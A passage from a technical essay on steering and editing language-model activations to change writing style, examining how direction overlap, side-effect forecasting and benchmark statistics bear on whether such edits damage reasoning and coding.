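Uneven variation across coordinates can also exaggerate or hide an overlap. Suppose activations typically vary by 10 units along the first coordinate and by 1 along the other two. The style difference is (10, 1, 0) and the capability difference is (10, 0, 1). Their cosine is 0.99, almost all of it from the first coordinate. Dividing each coordinate by its typical variation gives (1, 1, 0) and (1, 0, 1), whose cosine is 0.5. If the third coordinate also varied by 10, the differences (10, 1, 0) and (0, 1, 10) would have a raw cosine of 0.01 and a rescaled cosine of 0.5. Whitening generalizes this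 rescaling by also correcting for correlations between coordinates. The edit moves the raw activations, so the whitened cosine isn't automatically the better measure. I would compute both and be wary when they disagree.

The cosine between two directions also depends on the layer. *ORBIT* (2026) reports that the same pair of tone directions can be nearly orthogonal at one layer and strongly opposed at another. A developer therefore needs the cosine at each layer they edit.

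A capability may also need several directions. If u₁ to uₖ are at right angles to one another and together represent the capability, the share of the style direction's squared length that lies among them is

share = (v·u₁)² + (v·u₂)² + ... + (v·uₖ)²

With three such directions, each at a cosine of 0.3 to v, the share is 0.27, the same as for a single direction with a cosine of 0.52, although none of the three cosines would be worrying on its own. For random directions the expected share is k/d, or 0.0007 here. If the style also has several directions, the developer can compute the share for each and average the shares. When both subspaces have the same number of directions, this average is the overlap measure Nadaf used to compare persona subspaces.

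### From a cosine to a loss of signal

Suppose a layer writes a capability signal of strength s along the direction c, and a later layer reads it along c. The developer ablates a style direction v whose cosine with c is ρ. Ablation turns the signal sc into s(c − ρv), and the later layer reads

s(c − ρv)·c = s(1 − ρ²)

The table compares this with subtracting 3 units of v, which changes the reading along c by −3ρ whatever the signal's strength.

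| Cosine between style and capability | Signal left after ablation | Change in reading after subtracting 3v |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 99% | −0.3 |
| 0.3 | 91% | −0.9 |
| 0.5 | 75% | −1.5 |
| 0.7 | 51% | −2.1 |

The loss from ablation grows with the square of the cosine, so small overlaps cause very little loss. A weight edit with α = 1.3, within the range that Xu and Sheng found best for chat styles, removes 1.3 times as much as ablation and would leave only 36% of the signal at a cosine of 0.7.

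These percentages cover only the capability's own signal, but style also contributes to the reading along c. At a cosine of 0.7, a token with 1 unit of capability and 2 units of style has a reading of 1 + 2 × 0.7 = 2.4, which ablation lowers to 0.51. Later layers may have adapted to readings that include style, in which case the relevant drop is from 2.4 rather than from 1. A layer that reads the capability along a direction at right angles to v loses nothing. We also can't convert lost signal into lost accuracy in any general way. A model with 91% of the signal might still answer every question correctly, or it might have been so close to failing that the small loss causes errors.

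### Directions for reasoning and recall

To run the test, the developer needs a capability direction. Hong, Zhou and colleagues (2025) computed one in *The Reasoning-Memorization Interplay in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction* by contrasting reasoning questions with recall questions. GPT-4o scored each MMLU-Pro question from 0 (pure recall) to 1 (pure reasoning), and the researchers split the questions at 0.5. They also counted GSM8K and MGSM as reasoning, and factual questions and the humanities part of a Chinese exam benchmark as recall. The direction is the difference between the two groups' mean activations at the last token of the question, just before the model starts its answer.

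In two base models, a question's projection onto this direction closely tracked GPT-4o's score, with rank correlations of 0.84 and 0.75. Hong and colleagues also pushed four base models along the direction, towards reasoning on reasoning questions and towards recall on recall questions, tuning the strength on validation data. Accuracy on the reasoning half of MMLU-Pro rose from 29.2% to 44.7% in Gemma 2 9B, the largest gain. GSM8K accuracy rose by 0.8 to 4.1 points. Pushing away from reasoning did more harm on GSM8K problems with changed numbers than on the originals, which suggests that the direction affects more than the retrieval of memorised solutions.

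The same push away from reasoning improved accuracy on the recall half of MMLU-Pro. A style edit that overlaps with this direction could raise one kind of score while lowering another, so a developer can't judge whether an edit is safe from the sign of the cosine. The direction is also a poor guide to coding, because Python tasks, including HumanEval, fell near the boundary between the two groups. Hong and colleagues take this to mean that coding uses both abilities.

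Like a badly matched contrast between registers, a contrast between mathematics problems and trivia can pick up differences other than the intended one. In *Beyond Fixed Directions*, Nabi (2026) found that prompt length alone separated one such pair of datasets with an AUROC of 0.994. Nabi then built a set of 400 questions with similar lengths on both sides, which reduced the AUROC from length alone to 0.66. But a classifier that saw only which words each question contained still reached 0.991, barely below the 1.000 from a direction in the model's activations. Hong and colleagues argue against a purely superficial explanation because their direction separated the groups across several subjects, formats and languages, but vocabulary could still contribute. If the reasoning questions are also more formal, a high cosine similarity with a corporate direction may just mean that both directions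 partly encode formality. The developer can reduce this risk by writing half of each group in plain prose and half in corporate prose.

Nabi also compared Qwen3-0.6B with a version trained further with reinforcement learning. A direction computed separately in each model separated the questions perfectly, but the average cosine between the two directions was only 0.45. A developer should therefore compute both the capability direction and the style direction in the finished model, rather than take the capability direction from the base model. This is one study of one very small model, but finding the direction again takes little compute.

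### Can reasoning and recall be separated?

Idioms are hard to classify as either recall or reasoning, because a model can memorise what "kick the bucket" means but has to use the context to tell when someone has literally kicked a bucket. In *Multilingual Idioms in Sentences and Conversations Across High-, Medium-, and Low-Resource Languages*, Almheiri, Elbouardi and colleagues (2026) collected 2,278 idioms in 18 languages and dialects, and wrote figurative and, where possible, literal uses of each. They used Hong and colleagues' method to compute directions that separate reasoning from recall, once from their idiom prompts and once from MMLU-Pro, and steered Llama-3.1 8B and Qwen-3 4B both ways along these directions.

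Pushing the model towards reasoning and pushing it towards recall both slightly improved accuracy, by averages of 0.36 to 0.78 percentage points. If reasoning and recall were simply opposed, a push that helped one should often hurt the other. The push towards recall helped slightly more in all four comparisons. The MMLU-Pro directions worked about as well as those from the idioms. Almheiri and colleagues conclude that reasoning and recall are "not cleanly separable". They suggest that the model recalls an idiom's possible meanings and then uses the context to choose between them.

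The steering result only weakly supports this. Almheiri and colleagues tried 15 layers in one model and 17 in the other, then reported the best layer for each combination of language, task, push and source of directions. Picking the best of so many layers would produce small gains even if steering only changed a few answers at random. Their tests without steering support it a little more. Nine models picked the right figurative meaning 58.5% of the time on average from the idiom alone, and 74.1% of the time when they also got a context and the English meaning. But giving a model the meaning also removes much of the need to infer it.

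The explanation is still plausible, and it points to a gap in the cosine test. A reasoning-against-recall direction is a difference, so anything both kinds of question need equally, such as understanding the question, cancels out. A style direction could overlap heavily with that shared component and still have a cosine of 0 with the capability direction. Comparing questions the model answers correctly with similar ones it gets wrong might recover some of what the subtraction removes.

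### Removing the capability component before the edit

When the cosine is large, the developer can take the capability component out of the style direction, in the same way as the Assistant Axis earlier:

v' = v − c(c·v), rescaled to length 1

In the opening example, formality was f = (1, 0), careful arithmetic was g = (0.6, 0.8) and the activation was (4, 3). Removing the component along g from f gives (0.64, −0.48), or (0.8, −0.6) after rescaling. Ablating this new direction moves the activation to (2.88, 3.84). The arithmetic reading stays at 4.8, whereas ablating f would halve it. But the formality reading falls only from 4 to 2.88, while ablating f would reduce it to 0.

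In general, ablating v' preserves the full reading along c but leaves a share ρ² of the style signal. At a cosine of 0.3, 9% of the style signal remains, which a reader might never notice, but at 0.7, 49% remains. If there are several capability directions, the developer should orthogonalize them first, because subtracting overlapping directions one after another can put back part of what an earlier subtraction removed.

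Projections onto two directions can be dependent even when the directions are orthogonal. *I Bet You Did Not Mean That* (2024) proves this with activations spread evenly over a sphere. If an activation of length 1 has a projection of 0.9 onto the style direction, its projection onto an orthogonal capability direction can't exceed √(1 − 0.81), or about 0.44. Something similar can happen in a language model, because layers rescale the residual stream before using it.

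Side effects can persist after the overlap between directions is subtracted. Bhandari, Naseem and Nasim (2026), in *Do Personality Traits Interfere?*, computed directions for the Big Five personality traits and used them to steer two models with 8 billion parameters. In Llama-3-8B, steering openness up rather than down raised openness by 3.1 points on a scale from 1 to 5 and lowered neuroticism by 3.5. After they made all five directions orthogonal, the same steering raised openness by 2.9 points and lowered neuroticism by 3.0, so the side effect was still larger than the intended effect.

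Fluency was also lower with the modified directions. For upward steering on extraversion, it dropped from 4.9 to 3.8, although the 4.9 comes from an earlier study by some of the same researchers, *Activation-Space Personality Steering* (2025). Bhandari and colleagues think the subtraction removed shared components that the model needs to write well. The earlier study also found that forcing trait directions to be orthogonal made steering much less effective.

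I wouldn't apply the size of these side effects directly to capability. One model, GPT-4o-mini, scored all five traits, and it may tend to rate an open, curious speaker as less neurotic whatever the text contains. A mathematics benchmark avoids that problem because its questions have correct answers. But the main lesson probably applies to capability too, because later layers can still link style to reasoning.

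Sometimes the interference comes from the data. *Orthogonal and Parametrized Multi-Attribute Steering of LLMs* (2026) found that orthogonal directions made steering more robust but left some interference. It tried to separate warmth from sycophancy, but almost none of its examples were warm without being sycophantic. Subtraction can't reliably recover a distinction that the examples don't show. The same would be true of register and step-by-step working if only the examples in one register included the working.

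There is also no unique style direction to subtract from. *On the Non-Identifiability of Steering Vectors in Large Language Models* (2026) tested 50 random directions at right angles to each steering vector and found that changing the vector along nearly any of them had a negligible effect on behaviour. Suppose v has a cosine of 0.3 with the reasoning direction, and the developer adds a random vector of the same length. The cosine falls to about 0.21, which makes the new direction look safer, but it still pushes the model just as far along the reasoning direction as v did.

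### Side effects across 67 behaviours

Overlap sometimes predicts a side effect. In one experiment in *PERSONA*, the vectors for "nervous" and "careless" had a correlation of 0.60. Steering towards nervousness also increased carelessness, by 18% as much as it increased nervousness. The overlap correctly predicted that carelessness would increase, but not by how much. This was a single pair chosen for its high correlation, so it can't show how often such predictions are right.

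In *Forecasting Side Effects of Activation Steering*, Ong, Sim and colleagues (2026) tested it on a much larger scale, with 67 behaviours in Gemma-3-4B, Gemma-3-12B and Qwen2.5-7B. The behaviours included thoroughness, empathy, giving minimal answers and refusing harmful requests. For each behaviour, they computed a difference-in-means direction from prompts that expressed it and prompts that suppressed it. They kept a direction only if steering with it reliably changed its own behaviour, which left 52, 52 and 47 directions in the three models.

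They steered with each direction at five strengths, up to the point where the text began to degrade. The models answered 96 prompts, from coding questions to angry customer complaints, four times at each strength. Another model, Gemma-4-31B, scored every answer on all 67 behaviours, mostly from 1 to 4. For each prompt, they fitted a line to the scores against steering strength, then averaged the slopes across prompts. The results form a cross-effect matrix, with a row for each steered behaviour and a column for each measured one. Building it took about 128,000 answers per model.

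Between 33% and 50% of the pairs showed a statistically significant effect, so steering one behaviour typically changed 22 to 33 others. The median significant effect was 0.20 to 0.25 points over the full range of steering strengths. In a small control test, random directions changed scores by about 0.007.

A single pattern accounted for about 64% of the variation in the matrix. It ran from elaborate answers, with initiative, examples and step-by-step guidance, to terse ones. Answer length explained at most 19% of the effects, so the judge wasn't simply giving longer answers higher scores. In Gemma-3-4B, steering towards clear explanations of policy, probably the most corporate of the behaviours with strong effects, raised initiative by 1.09 points and lowered punchiness by 0.89. Steering away from corporate prose could therefore plausibly make a model leave out examples and intermediate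 steps too.

Ong and colleagues then tested how well the similarity between two directions predicted the effect of one behaviour on the other. They left out one behaviour at a time, fitted a line to the rest and predicted the missing effects. Raw cosine explained 6% of the variation in Gemma-3-4B, 1% in Gemma-3-12B and 19% in Qwen. The best of five similarity measures in each model explained between 19% and 23%. Whitening was best in both Gemma models and raw cosine was best in Qwen, but a developer would have to measure the side effects first to know this. The cosine with a refusal direction, which some researchers use as a safety check, also predicted poorly how steering changed refusals. In Gemma-3-4B, the correlation was between 0.01 and 0.24, depending on how they measured it.

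### Why a symmetric measure fails

The cosine of A with B equals the cosine of B with A, so a forecast based on it has to predict the same effect of A on B as of B on A. But Ong and colleagues found that, among pairs in which each behaviour significantly affected the other, 18 to 26% had effects of opposite sign. In Gemma-3-4B, steering towards thoroughness made the model disclose more uncertainty, but steering towards disclosing uncertainty made it less thorough. Any symmetric measure must get the sign of one effect wrong in such a pair. Noise is an unlikely explanation, because nearly all of these pairs kept both signs when the researchers split the prompts into random halves.

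Steering towards A can increase B even though steering towards B decreases A, because the vector that produces a behaviour can differ from the vector that detects it. Suppose steering adds (1, 0) for A and (0, 1) for B, while the model's later layers express A in proportion to the activation's dot product with (1, −0.5), and B in proportion to its dot product with (0.5, 1). Steering towards A then changes B by 0.5, and steering towards B changes A by −0.5. The cosine between the two steering directions is 0, which would suggest that neither affects the other behaviour.

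This can't fully explain why similarity failed, because most mutually significant pairs had matching signs, and a symmetric measure could have predicted those pairs well. Similarity also doesn't account for what happens between the steered layer and the output, or for how easily each behaviour changes. The choice of measured behaviour alone explained between 34% and 49% of the variation in effect size, since some behaviours shifted under almost any steering.

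### Following the push through later layers

Ong and colleagues' own forecast treats the steered and the measured behaviour differently, and it uses only ordinary, unsteered text:

1. Collect between 1,288 and 2,039 answers from the model, record the activations at the steered layer and at a layer four or five later, and have the judge score the answers.
2. For each behaviour j, train a linear probe rⱼ that predicts its score from the later activation.
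3. Fit a matrix W that predicts the later activation from the earlier one.
4. For a steering direction vᵢ, compute (Wvᵢ)·rⱼ. The sign predicts whether behaviour j will increase or decrease, and the size gives its place in a ranking.

The method carries one behaviour's steering direction forward and reads it with the other behaviour's probe, so the predicted effect of A on B can differ from that of B on A. It also covers behaviours that have no working steering direction, as long as a probe can detect them.

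Among the 10% of effects it predicted to be largest, the method got the sign right 68%, 78% and 71% of the time in the three models, compared with 50 to 58% for always guessing the more common sign. Raw cosine got 66%, 75% and 67% right on its own largest predictions, and a matched comparison found no reliable difference between the two methods. A large cosine therefore gives some information about the sign of a side effect, but a small one is much less useful, because significant side effects occurred at every level of similarity in one of the study's control experiments.

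Propagation ranked the side effects of a new direction better than raw cosine did. Its rank correlation with the measured effects was 0.35 to 0.39, compared with 0.14 to 0.28 for raw cosine. Measurement noise would have limited even a perfect forecast to between 0.83 and 0.91, so both methods left most of the ranking unexplained. These figures cover only the behaviours that the probes detected reliably. A developer running a safety check who tested only the tenth of effects that propagation ranked highest would find just 18 to 23% of the truly largest tenth.

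These results are a judge's ratings of the answers, not benchmark accuracy. On the coding prompts, for instance, the judge scored habits such as making code more secure, and no tests checked whether the code ran. Human ratings give the judge's scores limited support. One of the researchers rated examples of 15 important behaviours without seeing the judge's scores, and the two sets of ratings agreed well enough to meet the study's own standard on four of them.

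The developer could adapt the method to capability by adding a probe that predicts whether the model's answer to a GSM8K problem is correct. They would apply W to the corporate direction and check how much the result shifts the probe's prediction. Ong and colleagues didn't test this, and a correctness probe might mostly detect whether a problem is easy. Their method also models adding a vector of fixed size at one layer, so it doesn't directly cover ablation or a permanent edit to every layer's weights.

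## Measuring reasoning and coding after an edit

Ong and colleagues found that similarity between directions predicted side effects very poorly, so a developer who wants to know whether an edit harms reasoning or coding has to make the edit and test it. The basic test is to give the model the same problems before and after the edit. Finding out what caused a loss and using enough problems to detect one are harder.

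### Comparisons that explain a loss

Suppose an edit against corporate register lowers GSM8K accuracy from 86% to 80%. The direction may carry something the model needs for arithmetic, or any push of that size might do the same harm. Plain replies may also be less accurate however the model comes to write them, perhaps because they skip the working. Two more runs help to tell these explanations apart. In one, the developer edits along a random direction. In the other, a prompt asks the unedited model for the same plain style. Here are invented scores for each explanation:

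| Run | The direction carries capability | Any push this large does harm | The style itself costs accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unedited | 86 | 86 | 86 |
| Style edit | 80 | 80 | 80 |
| Random direction, equal size | 86 | 80 | 86 |
| Prompt for the same style | 86 | 86 | 80 |

Real results will probably be mixtures, but they still point to different remedies. A cleaner direction might fix the loss in the second column, but it won't help if the model also loses six points when prompted to write plainly.

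Matching the size of a random edit takes some care. For addition, the developer can use a random vector of the same length. For ablation, removing a random direction is too weak a control, because at the chance-level cosine of about 1/64 it moves the activation by less than 2% of its length. The style direction v may account for much more. A fairer control subtracts the same amount along a random direction u:

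h' = h − u(v·h)

In the earlier worked example, the corporate vector had a projection of 6, so ablation and this control would both move it by 6 units. The developer should repeat the control with several random directions, since any one could be unusually harmful or harmless. *Genesis Steering* (2026) lists a random direction beside its extracted vectors, which makes it easier to see what the extracted vectors contribute.

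The prompt and the edit should also produce equally plain text. Comparing a strong edit with a mild prompt is a poor test of the methods, because the strong edit will usually look worse. The developer can have a blind judge score the register of every run, then plot accuracy against register for several strengths of edit. Testing only one strength can mislead, because damage can rise sharply between strengths. In the MidSteer experiment, the plain formula did almost no damage at strength 3 and a great deal at strength 5.

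*From Behavior to Mechanism* (2026) includes a run at strength zero to check the software. It uses greedy decoding, in which the model always picks the most likely next token, so any difference from the original answers must then come from the system that runs the model. With random sampling, answers differ even when nothing has changed. Kaplan (2026), in *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models*, therefore compares two independent samples from the same model. The difference between them should be close to zero, and its size shows how much of an apparent loss could be noise.

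Greedy decoding removes sampling noise but can misrepresent the damage from an edit. Kaplan's earlier study, *A Calibrated Instrument for Measuring How Inference Optimizations Affect Output Quality* (2026), tested two shortcuts that let a model skip some of its layers. They lowered quality ratings by 0.59 and 1.05 points under greedy decoding, and by about twice as much in a new run that used sampling and added multi-step problems. Because the new run changed both the decoding and the problems, we can't tell which mattered more, but it is safer to test with the settings and kinds of problem that users will have.

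The grading program can also make accuracy appear to fall when the model's answers are still correct. In *Certifying Compressed Language Models*, Singh (2026) kept one model's GSM8K outputs fixed and changed only the filter that extracts the final answer, and measured accuracy rose from 23.2% to 56.6%. A style edit could easily cause a similar grading error. In the honey example, the corporate reply contained "22" and the plain one "Twenty-two", so a grader that looks for digits would mark the plain reply wrong. The developer should read a sample of the answers newly marked wrong before blaming the edit.

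### What 164 problems can show

On HumanEval's 164 problems, a score of 80% has a standard error of √(0.8 × 0.2/164), or 3.1 percentage points. The difference between two independent scores has a standard error √2 times as large, or 4.4 points, and must be about twice that to be significant at the usual 5% level. A drop from 80% to 72% after an edit would therefore not be significant.

Both models answer the same problems, though, and the ones on which they agree tell us nothing about the difference. Suppose that, out of n problems, the edited model loses b that it used to solve and gains c that it used to miss. Then

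change = (c − b)/n

standard error = √(b + c − (b − c)²/n)/n

For example, the unedited model solves 131 problems and the edited one solves 125, failing ten that the unedited model solved and solving four that it failed. The drop is 3.7 percentage points, with a standard error of 2.3 points instead of the 4.6 that treating the runs as independent would give. The 95% interval still runs from a loss of 8.1 points to a gain of 0.8.

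*When LLMs get significantly worse* (2026) recommends an exact one-sided version of McNemar's test for this situation. If the edit made no difference, each changed problem would be equally likely to be a loss or a gain. The chance of ten or more losses among 14 changes is then 9%. If the model had lost six problems and gained none, the total score would have fallen by the same amount, but the chance of six losses in six changes would be only 1.6%. The total scores before and after the edit therefore don't show how strong the evidence is, which is a good reason to publish the result on every problem.

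Sampling several answers to each problem helps too, because it averages out the randomness in each answer. Wang (2025), in *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals*, calculates that on HumanEval, at 50% accuracy, the smallest significant difference between two typical models is 11 points without pairing, 8 with pairing, and 2 to 4 with pairing and averaging. More answers can't make up for having few problems, and translations of one problem don't count as separate problems. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (2024) treats such related questions as a cluster, and gives MGSM as a case where this is needed.

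Failing to detect a loss doesn't show that an edit is safe, because a small benchmark can miss even a large one. To claim that an edit is safe, a developer needs to decide in advance how much loss is acceptable, say 2 points, and claim equivalence only if the 90% confidence interval for the change in score lies wholly within 2 points of zero. A developer who sets the margin after seeing a 3-point loss may choose 4 points to accommodate it. Singh audited 16 published claims that a compressed model was as good as the original, and none had declared a numerical margin beforehand.

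Singh also gives the number of problems needed for an 80% chance of passing this test when the true difference is zero:

n = (2.49 × √d / m)²

Here m is the margin and d is the share of problems that only one of the two models gets right. In published comparisons of compressed and original models, the median d was 7.7% for GSM8K and 14% for MMLU. At these rates, a 2-point margin would require 1,184 GSM8K problems or 2,164 MMLU questions, and a 1-point margin would require four times as many. By this standard, the capping experiment on the Assistant Axis used enough MMLU-Pro questions but somewhat too few from GSM8K and IFEval. Style edits may also change more answers than compression does, in which case even more questions would be needed.

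Singh gives no disagreement rate for HumanEval. If it is 12%, the median across all the benchmarks, HumanEval's 164 problems support a margin of only about 6.7 points. A 2-point margin would require 1,855 problems.

The developer should also report how many answers flip after the edit, since gains and losses can cancel out in the accuracy score. *Accuracy is Not All You Need* (2024) found that compression usually changed accuracy by 2% or less, while 5% or more of the answers could flip. In Singh's data, the model was right on different questions in 128 of the 145 comparisons where accuracy was identical before and after. Some flips come from sampling, so the developer should compare the number of flips after the edit with the number between two runs of the unedited model.

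Running seven benchmarks at five edit strengths makes 35 comparisons. One or two will probably look significant at the 5% level even if the edit does nothing. The developer should choose the main benchmark and strength before running the final test.

### Eight styles written into the weights

Xu and Sheng ran the most direct published test of style edits. They claim "high style adherence while preserving core capabilities", and tested this mainly on Llama 3 8B and Qwen2.5-7B. The eight styles were happy, sad, concise, verbose, Chinese, French, poetic and rap.

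To find each direction, they ran 10,000 ordinary instructions through the model with and without a system prompt for the style. They took the difference in mean activations at the last token in each layer, leaving out the top and bottom 5% of layers. They tried each layer's direction in turn, editing the output matrices throughout the model, and used a GPT-4 model to pick the best one. The selection prompt in their appendix is about jailbreaks, not style, so it's unclear how they used the GPT-4 model to score style. They tuned the strength α separately for each style, getting values of 1.1 to 1.4, and didn't use the final test questions for tuning.

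That test was the Vicuna benchmark, here 320 harmless requests. GPT-4o scored the answers from 1 to 10 and separately decided whether each was in the right style. These are the averages over the eight styles for Llama 3 8B:

| Method | Answer score | Answers in the style |
|---|---|---|
| Unedited model | 7.89 | 0% |
| System prompt | 7.62 | 99% |
| Further training (DPO) | 7.71 | 82% |
| Edit, α = 1.0 | 5.23 | 45% |
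| Edit, tuned α | 7.13 | 95% |
| Tuned edit, then DPO | 7.95 | 96% |

DPO, or direct preference optimisation, trains a model on pairs of better and worse answers. Xu and Sheng used 10,000 examples per style.

The tuned edit lowered the answer score by 0.76, almost three times as much as the system prompt. The prompt also produced the style slightly more often, although Xu and Sheng write that the edit had substantially higher adherence. Their claim holds only for mixed styles, where a prompt worked 75% of the time and edits that combined pessimistic or emoji-filled writing with poetry worked 92 to 95% of the time. These figures give a developer who wants one simple style, and has room for it in the prompt, little reason to edit the weights.

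The loss of 0.76 doesn't measure capability alone, because the judge was instructed to consider helpfulness, relevance, accuracy, level of detail and style together. A concise answer could lose points for lack of detail even if it was entirely correct. The score for α = 1.0 is also strangely low. Missing style can't easily explain this, because the unedited model had no style at all and scored 7.89. A weaker edit would normally do less damage than a stronger one, so something in the procedure may have differed between these runs. Xu and Sheng also report results for 14 models, with losses typically below 0.5 points, but give no error bars and no comparison with random directions.

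Their benchmark results give a clearer picture:

| Benchmark | Llama 3 8B | After edit | Qwen2.5-7B | After edit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU | 69.24 | 68.75 | 70.12 | 69.44 |
| BigBench (knowledge) | 46.72 | 46.17 | 47.57 | 46.90 |
| AGIEval | 44.15 | 43.33 | 45.32 | 44.10 |
| ARC | 68.84 | 68.16 | 70.54 | 69.80 |
| Winogrande | 78.41 | 77.65 | 79.05 | 78.28 |
| HellaSwag | 84.57 | 83.61 | 85.25 | 84.27 |
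| TruthfulQA | 59.05 | 55.64 | 60.17 | 56.81 |

AGIEval consists of questions from human exams, ARC consists of school science questions, and the next two benchmarks mostly test common sense. All 14 scores fell, so the edit probably reduces performance slightly in general. The claim that knowledge survives looks sound for MMLU. The full benchmark has about 14,000 questions, and at Singh's typical rate of disagreement, the standard error of the change would be about 0.3 points. A loss of 0.5 or 0.7 points would be well within a 2-point margin.

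Scores on TruthfulQA fell by 3.4 points in both models. The benchmark has only 817 questions, but a loss of that size in two models is unlikely to be chance. Xu and Sheng suggest, but didn't test, that the edit makes the models more willing to make unsupported claims confidently. That possibility matters for plain prose because plain writing often drops hedges.

The tests are too narrow to support the broader claim that the edits preserve capability. None of the benchmarks involves writing code. MMLU and AGIEval include some mathematics, but a drop there may not show in a combined score, and none of the benchmarks is devoted to mathematics, as GSM8K is. The table also doesn't identify the style tested, and a model edited to sound happy might score quite differently from one edited to rap.

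The edits also mostly add a style, while the developer in this case wants to remove one. Llama rarely writes poetry, but corporate prose may be present in most of its answers, including its mathematical working, so removing the direction for it could change far more of the model's normal behavior than amplifying poetry does. The concise style is the closest to a removal, but Xu and Sheng don't report separate benchmark scores for it.

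An attempt to edit a model into a botanist who specialised in subtropical orchids failed. The edited model was inconsistent and lacked the knowledge it showed when a prompt described the same character. Apparently, a direction can give a model an expert's manner without the expert's knowledge.

### Role vectors across eight subjects

In *Can Role Vectors Affect LLM Behaviour?*, Potertì, Seveso and Mercorio (2025) tested whether a persona direction might improve a model's answers. They computed vectors for 29 roles, from chemist to sheriff, in seven models with 1 to 9 billion parameters. For each role, Claude 3.5 Haiku wrote 128 requests that such a person might make. The role vector is the average activation on those requests minus the average on 128 general instructions.

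This contrast has the same topic problem as the one between corporate and personal text. A chemist's requests are mostly about chemistry, so the vector may represent the subject more than the person. Potertì and colleagues checked this by adding each vector at triple strength while the model explained a meaningless symbol, then using Claude to judge whether the explanation suited the role. Of the vectors that improved accuracy, only 30% passed in their largest model, Gemma 2 9B, and 6 to 7% passed in the two models below 2 billion parameters.

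The main test used 2,457 MMLU questions in eight subjects. For each role, the researchers picked the layer and token position where adding the vector most improved accuracy in the role's own subject, as long as ablating it there didn't also improve accuracy. They added the vector at one layer but ablated it at every layer. The percentages below are relative, so −25% from an accuracy of 0.29 is a loss of about 7 percentage points.

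| Subject | Gemma 2 9B accuracy | Add "mathematician" | Ablate "mathematician" | Ablate "politician" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Economics | 0.67 | +2.1% | −15.4% | +5.7% |
| Electrical engineering and computer science | 0.66 | −1.2% | −21.0% | +3.1% |
| Law | 0.69 | +0.7% | −20.1% | +5.0% |
| Mathematics | 0.29 | +9.5% | −25.0% | +46.4% |
| Medicine | 0.70 | +4.2% | −16.0% | +3.6% |
| Natural science | 0.53 | +2.2% | −19.2% | +18.2% |
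| Politics | 0.93 | +1.1% | −9.7% | −1.6% |
| Psychology | 0.80 | +1.3% | −7.5% | −3.8% |

Adding a role vector usually changed accuracy by a few percent. The nurse vector raised mathematics accuracy by 16.7%, which weakens Potertì and colleagues' reading of the mathematician vector's gain there as a sign of expertise. Removing the politician vector raised it by 46.4%, or about 13 percentage points. The unedited model scored barely above the 25% expected from guessing, so a vector might have helped by correcting a preference for certain answer letters. The scoring method makes this more likely, because it took the highest-scoring of the four letters as the answer, without having the model write out any working.

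The medical vectors also raised accuracy on a second benchmark, MedQA, from 52% to between 53.6% and 55.0%. MedQA was not used to choose the vectors, so this result is the best evidence for a real gain.

The MMLU figures are less reliable. Potertì and colleagues say they chose vectors on 70% of the questions and tested them on the other 30%, which left 75 test questions in electrical engineering and computer science. At an accuracy of 0.66, one more correct answer out of 75 would be a relative change of about 2%, but their table includes changes of 0.6% in that subject. One more correct answer out of all 247 questions in the subject would produce a change of that size, so the reported scores probably include the questions used to choose the vectors.

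Ablation is the more relevant operation for a developer who wants to remove a register. Ablating the mathematician direction lowered law accuracy from 0.69 to about 0.55, so the direction was not specific to mathematics. *Designing Role Vectors to Improve LLM Inference Behaviour* (2025), an earlier version of the study, gives details for Qwen-7B-Chat. In that model, ablating the mathematician direction changed no subject by more than 4.2%, but ablating the statistician direction left accuracy in all eight subjects between about 18% and 27%, no better than guessing. Ablating the dentist or teacher direction was nearly as destructive.

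The two versions don't explain why removing one direction does little harm while removing another does a lot. Their main comparisons are with the unedited model and include no random ablations of matched size. Still, it would have been hard to predict from the names alone that removing the statistician direction would severely lower psychology scores while removing the mathematician direction would hardly matter. The effects of removing a direction labelled "corporate" could be just as hard to predict. The earlier version also tried adding directions at triple strength. Adding the mathematician direction this way raised Qwen's mathematics score by 25%, from 0.24 to 0.30, but lowered its psychology score by 13.6%, and a single average over subjects would have hidden much of this difference.

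### Seven traits in short answers and marking

Multiple-choice tests can't measure how steering affects a model's written arguments. Wu and Henriksson tested this with ten science and English questions for pupils in grades 8 to 10. Qwen3-4B, Qwen3-32B and gpt-oss-20b each answered every question ten times without steering, and ten more times for each direction of the seven traits: evil, apathetic, hallucinating, humorous, impolite, optimistic and sycophantic. The models saw the marking rubric as they wrote. GPT-5.2 marked the answers, with scores rescaled from 0 to 1.

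Steering towards the traits changed the average score by 0.172 in Qwen3-4B, ignoring the sign, but by only 0.021 in Qwen3-32B. The largest single drops were 0.420 for humour in Qwen3-4B and 0.443 for evil in gpt-oss-20b. In Qwen3-4B, 13 of the 14 changes were significant, compared with seven in gpt-oss-20b and none in Qwen3-32B.

The result for Qwen3-32B doesn't show that steering was harmless. Each condition had 100 answers. If scores had a standard deviation of 0.35, which is a guess, the standard error of a difference between conditions would be about 0.05, and the test could miss a loss of nearly 0.1. The answers also came from just ten questions, so they amount to fewer than 100 independent observations.

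Performance fell much more on English questions than on science questions, with average changes of 0.261 and 0.070 in Qwen3-4B. Literary analysis was especially sensitive, while scores on a question about transport across cell membranes hardly changed even under the most harmful traits. Wu and Henriksson think this is because a factual rubric leaves little freedom in what to write, whereas interpretation requires the model to choose evidence and build an argument. If they are right, a test of short factual questions will underestimate the damage to open-ended work.

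Steering in either direction often lowered the score, as with humour and seriousness in Qwen3-4B. The failures included invented evidence, contradictions and planning notes left in the answer. Longer answers don't seem to explain the losses in general, although length and quality had a correlation of −0.47 in gpt-oss-20b. Wu and Henriksson conclude that the vectors often disturb the model rather than control its style. This is plausible, but they used only one steering strength and didn't report results for random vectors or for prompts that ask for the same traits, so they can't separate the effect of a trait from the effect of adding any large vector.

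Every model then marked all 4,500 answers, once without steering and once under each of the 14 steered conditions. This tests a different skill, judging someone else's work. Models steered towards evil or impoliteness marked more harshly, and those steered towards good or optimism marked more generously. The average mark changed by at most 0.030 in both Qwen models. In gpt-oss-20b, steering away from evil raised it by 0.233, and steering towards factuality lowered it by 0.101.

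This could matter outside schools, because a company might use one edited model to write plain replies and also to review code or grade other models. Of the seven traits, impoliteness is the closest to a lack of corporate courtesy, and it lowered the marks Qwen3-4B gave by 0.028. The change was small, but a developer who measured only the model's own answers would miss it. Wu and Henriksson suggest having the steered model mark answers that people have already graded, then correcting or rejecting any setting that moves the average mark too far.

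### Evidence on coding

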